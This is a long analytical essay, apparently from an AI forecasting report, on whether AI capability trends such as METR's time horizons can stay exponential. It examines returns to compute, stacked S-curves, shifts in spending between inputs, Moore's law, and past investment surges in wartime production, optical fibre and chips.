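A constant return is partly a property of the time horizon as a measure. Suppose another measure, $Z$, depends only on the horizon. Its return is

$$r_Z = r \times \frac{d \ln Z}{d \ln Y}$$

which is constant only if $Z$ is a power of the horizon. Most familiar measures are not. The table below follows one model line as its horizon doubles four times, with a return of 0.454. The third column uses a rule of thumb from Lewis, who found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's whole set of tasks. The last column assumes that a model is equally likely to fail at every step of a task:

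| Effective compute | Time horizon | Score on METR's tasks | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 30 minutes | starting score | 25% |
| 4.6× | 1 hour | +6 points | 50% |
| 21× | 2 hours | +12 points | 71% |
| 97× | 4 hours | +18 points | 84% |
| 450× | 8 hours | +24 points | 92% |

Each row requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. The horizon grows exponentially, the score rises in a straight line, and success on the one-hour task flattens towards 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes two software engineers who would experience this differently. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants fewer failures in each interval, so further progress eventually makes little difference to her. The other wants to hand over the longest task he can, so he keeps benefiting.

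Lewis doubts that the time horizon in minutes, which grows exponentially, is the real measure of capability. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger gain in minutes than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. That gain was 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Counting doublings seems closer to how people experienced the models.

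He suggests that the exponential comes from the human times that define the scale. The time a person needs tends to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so an AI that improved in equal steps would complete tasks whose human times grow by equal factors. This is plausible, since studies of human test-takers find a similar pattern. Forecasters still need the horizon to predict when AI will complete month-long tasks, even if it isn't a deeper measure of capability. But the argument does mean that a constant return isn't evidence that intelligence itself grows exponentially, or that compute yields no diminishing returns. On METR's raw scores, each further 6 points takes 4.6 times as much effective compute as the previous 6.

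*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses another scale, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. It assumes that long tasks become rarer according to a power law, so each doubling of the horizon removes a fixed fraction of the tasks that only people can do. If that fraction were a quarter, successive doublings would raise AI's share from 40% to 55%, then 66%, then 75%, with the gains shrinking even though the horizon's doubling time stays constant.

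The measured return depends on the choice of tasks, even when the unit stays the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The new tasks could not have changed how the models were trained, so the whole difference must come from the return, which was 22% higher on the new suite if both estimates cover the same models. A return measured on one set of tasks therefore shouldn't be combined with a trend measured on another.

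The choice of success rate should matter less. If $\beta$ is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same return and the same doubling time.

### An experiment on current models

A developer could measure the capability gained per doubling much better by training models of several sizes with one current recipe, including its reinforcement learning. Each model would need the same ratio of training text to parameters, and none could be distilled from a larger one. METR or another evaluator would then run all of them on the same long tasks, with a compute limit per attempt high enough that raising it would make little difference.

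Three model sizes covering a 100-fold range of compute would be enough to separate the main estimates. The largest model's horizon should be about 8 times as long as the smallest model's if the return is 0.454, 17 times if it is 0.62 and 30 times if it is 0.74. Individual horizons can be very uncertain, but much of that error should cancel when the models attempt the same tasks. Detecting a mild bend would take a wider range of sizes or many more tasks, because with a $\rho$ of −0.05, the second tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the horizon about 2.5-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

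Repeating the experiment with a training recipe from two years earlier would show whether new methods change the slope. If the two lines were parallel, better methods would be equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute, as the growth equation assumes. If the lines spread apart at larger sizes, the capability gained per doubling would depend on the recipe, and an estimate from one generation of models would not apply to the next.

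The cost would be small for a leading lab. At about 4.5×10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the price assumed earlier for GPT-4, training runs of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations would cost about $25 million in total for each recipe. OpenAI spent 200 times that on research compute in 2024. Labs already train smaller models to predict how large ones will perform, so some may have most of the necessary data and only need to test the models on long tasks and publish the results.

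## How successive methods can add up to a straight trend line

A capability trend can stay straight even if every method behind it eventually stops improving, as long as developers keep finding new ones. The trend then depends on how often they find new methods and how much further each one can raise capability.

### One method and its ceiling

The usual model of a single method is the S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. Its simplest formula is the logistic:

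$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-\tau)}}$$

Here $P$ is performance, $K$ is the ceiling, $\tau$ is the midpoint (the date when performance reaches half the ceiling) and $r$ is the log growth rate while the ceiling is still far away. Performance climbs from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in $\ln 81 / r$ years. On a logarithmic chart, the curve starts as a nearly straight line and then bends until it is flat, rather than forming an S, as Burg and Ausubel (2021) point out in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*.

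### A line made of S-curves

Suppose that each new method has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and a midpoint two years later, and that $r$ is 2, so a young method improves 7.4-fold a year. The table follows four such methods and compares the best of them with a straight line on a logarithmic chart:

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Method D | Best method | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
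| 0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 50 | 18 | 3.4 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 88 | 119 | 25 | 119 | 158 |
| 4 | 10 | 98 | 500 | 180 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 881 | 1,192 | 1,192 | 1,581 |
| 6 | 10 | 100 | 982 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The best performance rises 1,000-fold in six years, doubling every 7.2 months on average. Annual growth alternates between 2.4-fold and 4.2-fold, but performance never falls much more than a third below the straight line. On a chart covering several powers of ten, these deviations would look like a slight wobble.

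If the midpoints are $\Delta$ years apart and each ceiling is $q$ times the last, then

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\Delta \ln 2}{\ln q}$$

The line stays straight as long as $\Delta$ and $\ln q$ keep the same ratio. It bends if the waits get longer or the steps get smaller:

| Years between methods | Each ceiling relative to the last | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10× | 7.2 months |
| 4 | 100× | 7.2 months, with visible plateaus |
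| 3 | 10× | 10.8 months |
| 2, then 3, then 4 | 10× | 7.2, then 10.8, then 14.4 months |
| 2 | 10×, then 5×, then 2.5× | 7.2, then 10.3, then 18.2 months |

A chart of the best models shows little early sign that the next method has failed to appear. If nothing followed method D, performance in year 7 would be about 8,800 instead of 11,900, a gap that could be mistaken for noise. In year 8, it would be 9,800 instead of 50,000.

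In AI, new methods usually build on old ones instead of replacing them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, therefore multiply S-curves together. They prove a result about $k$ equally steep curves whose midpoints are $\alpha$ units of time apart. Between the first midpoint and the last, the product at time $x$ is roughly

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

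Its log growth rate is $k - x/\alpha$, which falls by one each time another curve passes its midpoint. All the methods contribute to growth at first, then drop out one by one, so a fixed set produces a line that bends downward long before the last method levels off. To keep the line straight, developers would have to add new methods as old ones dropped out.

### Shifting money between inputs

Developers can also keep a line straight without discovering anything. When one input costs more or yields less, they can spend more on another that they already know how to use. This is input substitution. Suppose the time horizon grows through two inputs, larger pre-training runs and more reinforcement learning:

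| Year | Gain from pre-training | Gain from reinforcement learning | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0× | 1.1× | 3.3× |
| 2 | 2.2× | 1.5× | 3.3× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 2.2× | 3.3× |
| 4 | 1.1× | 3.0× | 3.3× |

The horizon doubles every seven months throughout, although by the fourth year almost all the growth comes from the input that contributed very little in the first year.

Developers can greatly scale up an input that takes up little of the budget without raising the total much. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) for its reasoning model R1-Zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised total training compute by only a third, whereas ten times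 as much pre-training would have raised it almost tenfold. This advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the budget.

Chipmakers have also relied on two inputs, transistor density and chip area, which multiply to give the number of transistors on a chip. Burg and Ausubel found that density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards, while area doubled every 8.3 years. Since the logarithmic growth rates of density and area add, larger chips supplied about 15% of the growth in transistors per chip in the first period and 25% in the second. This softened the slowdown, but the doubling time for transistors per chip still lengthened from 14 months to 25.

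A method can appear to reach its ceiling because firms are moving to its successor. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen studied disk-drive components, including the heads that read and write data, which manufacturers once made from ferrite and later from thin films. Components followed S-curves, but some firms got far more out of an old technology than others before progress flattened. He argued that forecasting that a technology was maturing could itself slow its progress, because a firm that expects a ceiling stops investing. Firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old components.

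When growth in one input slows, developers have an immediate reason to move money to another, so substitution tends to happen when it is needed to keep the trend steady. A discovery may come years too early or too late. But substitution stops working once every input has become expensive to increase, while discoveries could in principle continue.

### Moore's law as a series of pulses

Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known straight trend line in technology. Burg and Ausubel argue that the growth came in pulses. They took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013 and fitted a sum of logistic curves to the logarithm of transistor density, so each pulse multiplied density. They found six pulses, in which density typically rose about tenfold in six years, then hardly changed for at least three.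 Possible causes of the pulses include a new kind of transistor in the 1960s, silicon gates around 1971 and deep-ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s.

The formula for stacked S-curves gives a doubling time between each pair of successive pulses:

| Midpoint of pulse | Years since previous midpoint | Ceiling relative to previous pulse | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 6 | 19× | 17 months |
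| 1980 | 8 | 8× | 32 months |
| 1991 | 11 | 11× | 38 months |
| 1999 | 8 | 22× | 22 months |
| 2008 | 9 | 13× | 29 months |

Even this famous line consists of uneven steps, so a forecaster with data from only one or two pulses could have misjudged the doubling time by a factor of two.

The flat periods may partly reflect how the curve was fitted. To find starting values for the fit, Burg and Ausubel used an algorithm that searched for bursts of growth followed by at least four nearly flat years, so it was likely to find plateaus. Six pulses did score better than two on a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters, but the improvement was much smaller than that from a pair of exponential phases to two pulses. Density clearly didn't grow at one steady rate, but the evidence for exactly six pulses is weaker.

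Keeping the line fairly straight also took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates how many researchers the semiconductor industry could pay for by dividing its research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on which research is counted, but it was at least eightfold across the industry. At 2014 productivity, the 1971 research effort would have raised density by about 2% a year.

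Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chips have become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that doubling their density again takes many more researchers. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but forecasters still face the same problem, because research effort had to double about every ten years to keep density doubling every two years.

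Each technology may get harder to improve, but people can invent new ones, as electric power followed steam. The United States kept finding new technologies only by spending far more on research. Bloom and colleagues also tested whether new product lines are enough to sustain growth. If they were, a constant number of researchers could keep the whole economy growing. But US research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, and productivity growth did not rise with it.

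### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Ge and colleagues apply stacked S-curves to METR's time horizons. In their account, larger models and datasets drove progress until scaling became too expensive, and training models to reason then became the main driver. They fitted one S-curve to each source of progress, using 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve for base models reached its midpoint in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The curve for reasoning was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, so further progress would soon have needed another breakthrough. Their forecast therefore fell below METR's from July 2026.

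The plateau had not appeared by November 2026, when the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months and Kinniment and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. A simpler fit by Ge and colleagues, which used a single S-curve, failed even sooner. Its midpoint was in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its ceiling, twice the midpoint value, had to be below about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached an estimated 12 hours, and the lower bound of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is also above that ceiling.

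The single S-curve had appeared to fit past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominated the result, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, and they offered their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. Still, its failure shows how easily a curve that fits past data can mispredict even the next few months.

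Experiments on reinforcement learning provide more direct evidence of ceilings. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train models, mostly on mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. They described the results with

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the success rate after training with compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer, for example, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. For their best recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely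 predicted its results up to 100,000.

Each of these ceilings applies to one model trained on one set of problems, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. The ceilings are hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most developers can afford. Before then, a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-curve. Both curves gave reliable predictions in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but were less reliable for coding and planning. A developer who has not yet reached the plateau therefore can't tell from the fit alone how much more improvement the method will produce.

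Developers can also use more compute each time someone runs a model, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. *METR time horizons now 10x year* mentions both Toby Ord's view that this has been the main source of recent gains and a rebuttal of it. If he is right, part of the trend has come at a recurring cost, because a company pays for training once but for longer reasoning on every task.

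Reinforcement learning may also have a limit that more compute won't remove. It needs clear, quick feedback, which, as Newsroom America notes, is often missing when someone has to decide what to research next. Developers may need another method for models to keep improving at such work.

It is unclear whether AI progress has come in pulses. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* sees pulses in the 80% time horizons, with near-stagnation after GPT-4, rapid gains as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the old slope after o3. But the commenter judged this by eye, and the uneven difficulty of METR's tasks could produce similar bends in the trend line. Epoch AI also links the recent acceleration on three of four capability measures to reasoning models.

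Large-scale reinforcement learning didn't cause a sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonable arguments that it would bring 8-hour time horizons by August 2025. Instead, the doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025. Developers seem to have spread the gains over many releases, which would make a burst of progress hard to recognise.

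### Will the next method arrive on time?

By stacking enough S-curves, an analyst can match any past trend, whether a straight line, a bend or a plateau, because each curve adds three adjustable numbers. When the plateau that Ge and colleagues expected did not appear, a defender of their model could have added another breakthrough to it. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that progress consists of stacked S-curves.

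The famous examples are also a biased sample. People study Moore's law because chipmakers kept finding a successor to each method. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, batteries and computer memory. Almost all improved considerably more slowly than Moore's law. The average wait between improvements ranged from just over a year for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lamps.

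They then tried to forecast the last five years of each technology from its earlier record. Without information about the market or the technology's history, a model of irregular steps and waits had a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.24 for assuming no change, 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. These results give no reason to expect improvements on a regular schedule, though they concern single technologies, and the best technology in each market may have followed a smoother path.

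Progress could be regular even if advances arrive at random, as long as they are small and numerous. Suppose that tenfold breakthroughs arrive at random, once every two years on average. The expected number in six years would be three, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and a four-year period would have about a one-in-seven chance of containing none. Now suppose that 10% improvements arrive at random, 12 times a year on average. Average growth is almost the same, but the standard deviation over six years falls from 58% of the expected number to 12%. With enough parallel lines of research, steady progress doesn't depend on when any particular discovery is made.

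This calculation assumes that the advances are independent, which is too optimistic for AI. Research teams share chips and budgets, so a spending cut could slow them all at once. Sood and colleagues also found that when more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps and after longer waits. They suggest that rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers.

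Investing on a regular schedule might also help keep the trend steady. Chipmakers treated the next doubling of density as a target, and Gordon Moore suggested that his law drove them to invest enough to meet it. New chips and larger budgets also give AI researchers regular chances to try methods at a larger scale, though those experiments may fail. If AI research resembles semiconductor research, keeping the same pace will take more effort with each doubling.

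The idea makes two testable predictions. If developers scale up one method while keeping the others fixed, the gains from that method should shrink. The next method should also show up in small trials before the current one levels off. In the numerical example, a new method performs about a third as well as the current best some ten months before overtaking it, so a lab could look for such a method long before the public trend changed.

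*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts more specifically that doubling times will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and can no longer grow so quickly. There was no sign of this by November 2026. If reinforcement learning's share levels off and the fast pace continues through 2027, either another source of progress has taken over or reinforcement learning was never the main cause. The labs' financial accounts could help distinguish these cases, because a change in the source of progress should appear as a shift in spending between pre-training, reinforcement learning and use of the models.

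## Past investment surges that steepened a technology's progress

A trend can also steepen for a few years because spending is growing unusually fast, then flatten when spending growth returns to normal. The surge leaves the technology more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but doesn't permanently raise its rate of improvement. American weapons production in the Second World War is the best-documented case. Optical fibre and computer chips followed a similar pattern in the late 1990s, but there is much less evidence that spending caused it.

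### How a surge changes a trend

Products tend to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model in which the cost of one unit at time $t$ is

$$c_t = c_0\,Z_t^{-b}\,e^{-at}$$

Here $Z_t$ is cumulative production, which economists call experience, and $b$ is how strongly cost falls as experience grows. $a$ is the rate at which cost would fall anyway, for example through advances in other industries. Cost therefore falls at a log rate of $a + b\,g_Z$, where $g_Z$ is the log growth rate of experience. While a surge in orders lasts, it raises $g_Z$.

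The same formula works for performance that rises with cumulative spending. Suppose $a$ is 0.10 a year and $b$ is 0.5. Spending has long grown 20% a year and now stands at 1 unit a year, so past spending adds up to 6 units. Then spending doubles every year for four years, reaching 16 units instead of 2.1. What happens next depends on whether spending stays high:

| Path of spending | Doubling time, years 1–4 | Years 5–8 | Years 9–12 | Performance in year 12 |
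|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surge, 20% growth throughout | 3.6 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 years | 9.9× |
| Surge, then 20% growth from the new level | 2.1 years | 2.6 years | 3.2 years | 25× |
| Surge, then a cut back to the old path | 2.1 years | 5.0 years | 4.5 years | 12× |

In the second row, the slope takes years to return to normal, because 16 units a year is still a lot compared with the 36 units spent so far. Performance ends up about 2.8 times as high as it would have been without the surge, and then grows at the old rate.

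In the third row, performance keeps improving, but more slowly than before the surge. Each year's spending is now small compared with the total, so it adds little. The lead over the no-surge path shrinks from 1.7-fold in year 4 to 1.2-fold in year 12. A forecaster who extended the 2.1-year doubling time from year 4 would have predicted a 49-fold gain by year 12, about twice the gain in the second row and four times the gain in the third.

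Some kinds of performance depend on current spending rather than cumulative spending. The size of an AI training run is one example, because a lab has to pay for every run. Its growth slows as soon as budget growth does, and a budget cut would make the next run smaller. Knowledge of better training methods accumulates, so a cut would slow the growth of that knowledge without erasing existing knowledge.

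### Why most booms prove little

Falling costs can cause rising production, because customers buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose experience has no effect on cost, which falls 5% a year for other reasons. Demand grows 10% a year regardless of price, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by another 1%. Production then grows about 15% a year while cost falls 5%. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 20%, the same figure that Theodore Wright reported for aircraft in 1936 and that made learning curves famous.

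Experience usually grows steadily over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of time itself, a collinearity problem that also affects compute and algorithms. A useful case needs a surge in spending that falling costs did not cause, and preferably a slowdown afterwards.

### American war production, 1940–45

The Second World War comes close to meeting both conditions. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Ilzetzki (2023) reports in *Learning by Necessity* that government purchases rose from 9% of output at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, then fell to 16% by 1948. Military need mostly determined what the government bought. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production of many weapons rose quickly, levelled off and then dropped, so experience was less closely correlated with time than usual.

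Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets from wartime records and estimated how much of the improvement came from experience and how much from a steady trend over time:

| What they measured | Average fall per month | Share from experience | Share from the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series, mostly aircraft | 6.6% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |
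| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 46% | 54% |

The middle row covers the widest range of products. Their costs fell about 9% a year, and would have fallen about 5% a year with no growth in experience. One of the largest spending surges in history therefore less than doubled the rate at which the typical weapon got cheaper. The surge caused only part of that increase, because manufacturers would have gained some experience in peacetime.

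Labour hours fell much faster, halving every 10 or 11 months, compared with an estimated 32 months without the added experience. Aircraft were a young and rapidly improving product, and manufacturers may also have saved labour by installing more machinery, which would reduce total cost less than labour hours.

Ford's M-20 armoured car shows that the gains could outlast the surge. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Labour hours per car plotted against cumulative production make roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, which fits a model where improvement depends on total production rather than the current rate. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity gains ended when production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern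 across their data.

The records cover only the war years, so they don't show the rate of progress before or after the surge, and the "without experience" figures are estimates from the model. Federal research also grew very fast during the war. If it made weapons cheaper, the model would attribute some of that effect to experience and some to the time trend. The estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappears if the model gives each branch of the War Department its own time trend, but the effect on labour hours remains.

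Ilzetzki has stronger evidence that demand itself raised productivity, though only for aircraft. Aircraft procurement peaked in 1943 at 10% of pre-war output. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly, so a simple comparison of plants would confuse cause and effect. He found clear signs of this problem in traditional learning-curve estimates, since the plants that later received more orders were already improving faster.

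He solved this by using changes in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more bombers and fewer fighters, every bomber plant faced higher demand, however efficient it was. He predicted demand at each production line from the national output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants. Each extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent, after allowing for how intensively the plant used its machines. If that held for large changes, a tenfold rise in demand would have roughly doubled productivity.

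The effect was 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already running close to capacity. Many manufacturers had built aircraft almost by hand before the war. Plants under pressure were more likely to adopt production lines, pass work to subcontractors and limit absenteeism. The surge worked partly because managers could not easily meet demand with their old methods.

### Optical fibre in the telecoms boom

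In the 1990s, telephone and Internet companies began using wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many signals through a single glass fibre at once, each on its own wavelength of light. According to Winzer's review of the technology's history, the capacity of commercial systems then doubled every year for about five years.

Essiambre and Tkach (2012) report in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* that the capacity of one fibre rose 10,000-fold over three decades, but only tenfold in the last of them. It must therefore have risen about 1,000-fold in the first two decades, which include the boom. The boom's five yearly doublings account for a factor of 32, leaving a factor of about 31 for the other 15 years. That is growth of about 26% a year, the same rate as in the last decade and far below the boom's 100%.

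By this rough arithmetic, the doubling time fell from three years to one during the boom, then returned to three. The inputs are round numbers, so the exact match between the doubling times before and after the boom is partly luck. If the boom lasted four years instead of five, the earlier doubling time would be 2.7 years, and if it lasted six, 3.5 years. In each case, the doubling time is clearly shorter during the boom.

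Telecommunications spending also surged and collapsed. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and of the bust to 2000. Noam (2006) describes how, after the crash, capital investment in the industry dropped by half, equipment manufacturing collapsed and research "withered". Capacity growth slowed in the same period, as we would expect if the investment surge had been speeding it up.

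But multiplexing came before most of the investment. In the late 1980s, engineers developed a practical optical amplifier that could boost many wavelengths at once, which made multiplexing worthwhile over long distances. Companies were deploying these systems by the mid-1990s. Hecht, in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*, argues that these advances matched the growth of the Internet so well that they set off the speculation. Investors' money probably helped manufacturers bring out larger systems sooner, but no one has estimated by how much. Capacity might have grown quickly with ordinary spending, since adding wavelengths to a fibre was easy once the amplifier existed.

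Demand had also jumped. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites data collected by Andrew Odlyzko, in which Internet traffic doubled every year from 1990 except in 1995 and 1996, when it grew 100-fold. This could explain why companies wanted more capacity, but it doesn't justify how much they bought. In 2000, WorldCom, a large network operator, was still claiming that traffic doubled every three months, which would be 16-fold growth a year. The OECD's *After the Telecommunications Bubble* reports that traffic grew less than companies had expected.

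The boom is also visible only in some measures. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015) reports that the data rate on a single wavelength rose steadily by about 20% a year. The acceleration in total capacity in the late 1990s therefore came from putting more wavelengths into each fibre.

Companies kept almost all their fibre in service after the investors left, and the world's installed length kept growing after 2000, at 15% a year instead of 30%. In *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond*, Tkach (2010) reports that systems installed early in the 2000s could each carry about as much as the entire network's traffic. He thinks this abundance is the main reason interest and investment in long-distance transmission declined. The systems were filling up by the end of the decade, so traffic took nearly ten years to catch up.

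Lack of money may not be the only reason for slower progress since then. Laboratory systems have come close to the Shannon limit, the theoretical maximum amount of information that a noisy channel can carry, and spending alone can't push a single fibre past that limit.

### Chip prices and chip technology in the late 1990s

Computer chips seem to offer an even clearer example. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, calculated how quickly prices fell after adjusting for improvements in quality:

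| Yearly fall in price | 1988–1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 30% | 63% | 41% |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 23% | 48% | 11% |
| All integrated circuits | 19% | 47% | 28% |

Prices began falling about twice as fast around 1994 or 1995, then returned to a slower decline after several years. Jorgenson (2001) linked the acceleration to the product cycle, which shortened from three years to two in 1995. He credited stronger competition between chipmakers and warned that the faster pace "could be temporary".

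Chip technology kept advancing at about the same pace when chip prices began to fall more slowly. The industry defines a technology cycle as the time it takes to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which halves the feature's area. Aizcorbe and colleagues found that the cycle averaged 3.0 years from 1969 to 1993, 2.2 years from 1995 to 2001 and 2.1 years from 2001 to 2005. Intel's production cost per transistor on its leading chips also fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, including after the boom had supposedly ended.

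Much of the swing in prices came from profit margins instead. Memory makers had added a lot of capacity, and their prices fell relative to costs in the late 1990s before recovering. For microprocessors, changes in margins and cost per transistor explain only about a quarter of the acceleration. Aizcorbe and colleagues think the rest reflects better chip designs and customers willing to pay more for speed as the Internet spread. If so, demand changed how much a given technical improvement counted in the price index.

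*Measuring Moore's Law* found that microprocessor performance improved much more slowly after 2000 than in the late 1990s. But in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) present evidence that the official price index substantially understated how fast prices later fell, so some of the apparent slowdown in price declines may come from the index.

None of this ties the faster cycle to a surge in spending. Besides competition, another possible cause is the shared roadmap that chipmakers began using to coordinate their plans in 1992. The timing is also uncertain, because the 2005 edition of the roadmap moved the start of the two-year cycle to 1998, about three years after prices had broken from trend. Chips are therefore weak evidence that spending surges speed up progress, but they show that prices can be a misleading measure of it. A forecaster who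 relied on prices would have seen a temporary boom when engineers had achieved a lasting increase in pace.

### A new technique without a measured surge

The cost of reading a human genome fell even more. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts it at $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in recent years, a 190,000-fold drop. The steepest decline began in 2008, when sequencing centres switched to new machines that read many DNA fragments in parallel.

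The timing suggests that the new machines steepened the trend. Public grants may have made them available some years earlier, but the cost record doesn't include what governments and companies spent to develop them. It also starts near the end of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the first human genome, so it can't show whether that project's spending had already steepened the trend. The case is better described as a new S-curve replacing an old one than as a demonstrated effect of spending.

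The effects of new techniques and spending are hard to separate because a promising method attracts investors, and their money pays for the trials that improve it. The wartime data are unusual because the decision to spend came from outside the industry. When investors decide what to fund, a rise in spending just before progress accelerates may only mean that they expected the acceleration.

### How long the fast periods lasted

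The table below converts the main trends into doubling times, or halving times for costs and prices. For wartime production, the third column is an estimate of what would have happened without added experience, since there are no comparable records from before the war:

| Measure | Fast period | Before, or without the surge | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime labour hours per unit | 1940–45 | 32 months | 10.5 months | No data |
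| Wartime unit cost | 1942–45 | 12–14 years | 7 years | No data |
| Capacity of one fibre | About 5 years | 3 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| Microprocessor price | 1994–2001 | 23 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| DRAM price | 1994–2001 | 33 months | 13 months | 71 months |
| Area of a chip's smallest feature | Mid-1990s onwards | 3 years | 2.2 years | 2.1 years |

The temporary accelerations lasted between about three and seven years, long enough to produce a convincing straight line on a logarithmic chart, especially if measurements are frequent. A steep trend that has lasted two or three years could therefore be part of a temporary surge.

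Progress after the booms varied more. Capacity per fibre returned to roughly its old rate of growth. Microprocessor prices kept falling somewhat faster than before their boom, while memory prices fell much more slowly, mainly because margins recovered. The numerical example predicts an unusually slow period after a deep cut in spending, and fibre is the obvious place to look for one. But a ten-year average can't reveal it, because progress could pause for two or three years and recover within the same decade.

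### The booms that people remember

As with Moore's law, these cases are a biased sample, because people rarely chart surges that achieved little. Estimates based on famous booms will therefore tend to exaggerate what a surge can do.

The wartime records roughly show the size of this bias, because they include ordinary goods as well as celebrated ones. In the dataset dominated by aircraft, each doubling of cumulative production cut labour hours by about 14%. Across the 523 military products, it cut unit cost by only about 4%. Some of the gap arises because labour hours and total costs are different measures, but some surely comes from the choice of product. Prices paid by the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing, rose during the war. Lafond and colleagues conclude that a demand stimulus is likely to work only for products whose costs have responded well to experience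 in the past.

Choosing the dates of a boom after seeing the data creates another bias, since almost any uneven series contains a few years that look fast. To guard against this, Aizcorbe and colleagues used a statistical test that searches for breaks at unknown dates and requires stronger evidence to account for the search. The test found strong evidence of breaks in microprocessor prices in 1994 and 2001. For memory chips, the evidence for the second break was weaker. The index of all integrated circuits showed only one break, in 1995, and only at the 10% significance level, even though its rate of decline had more than doubled.

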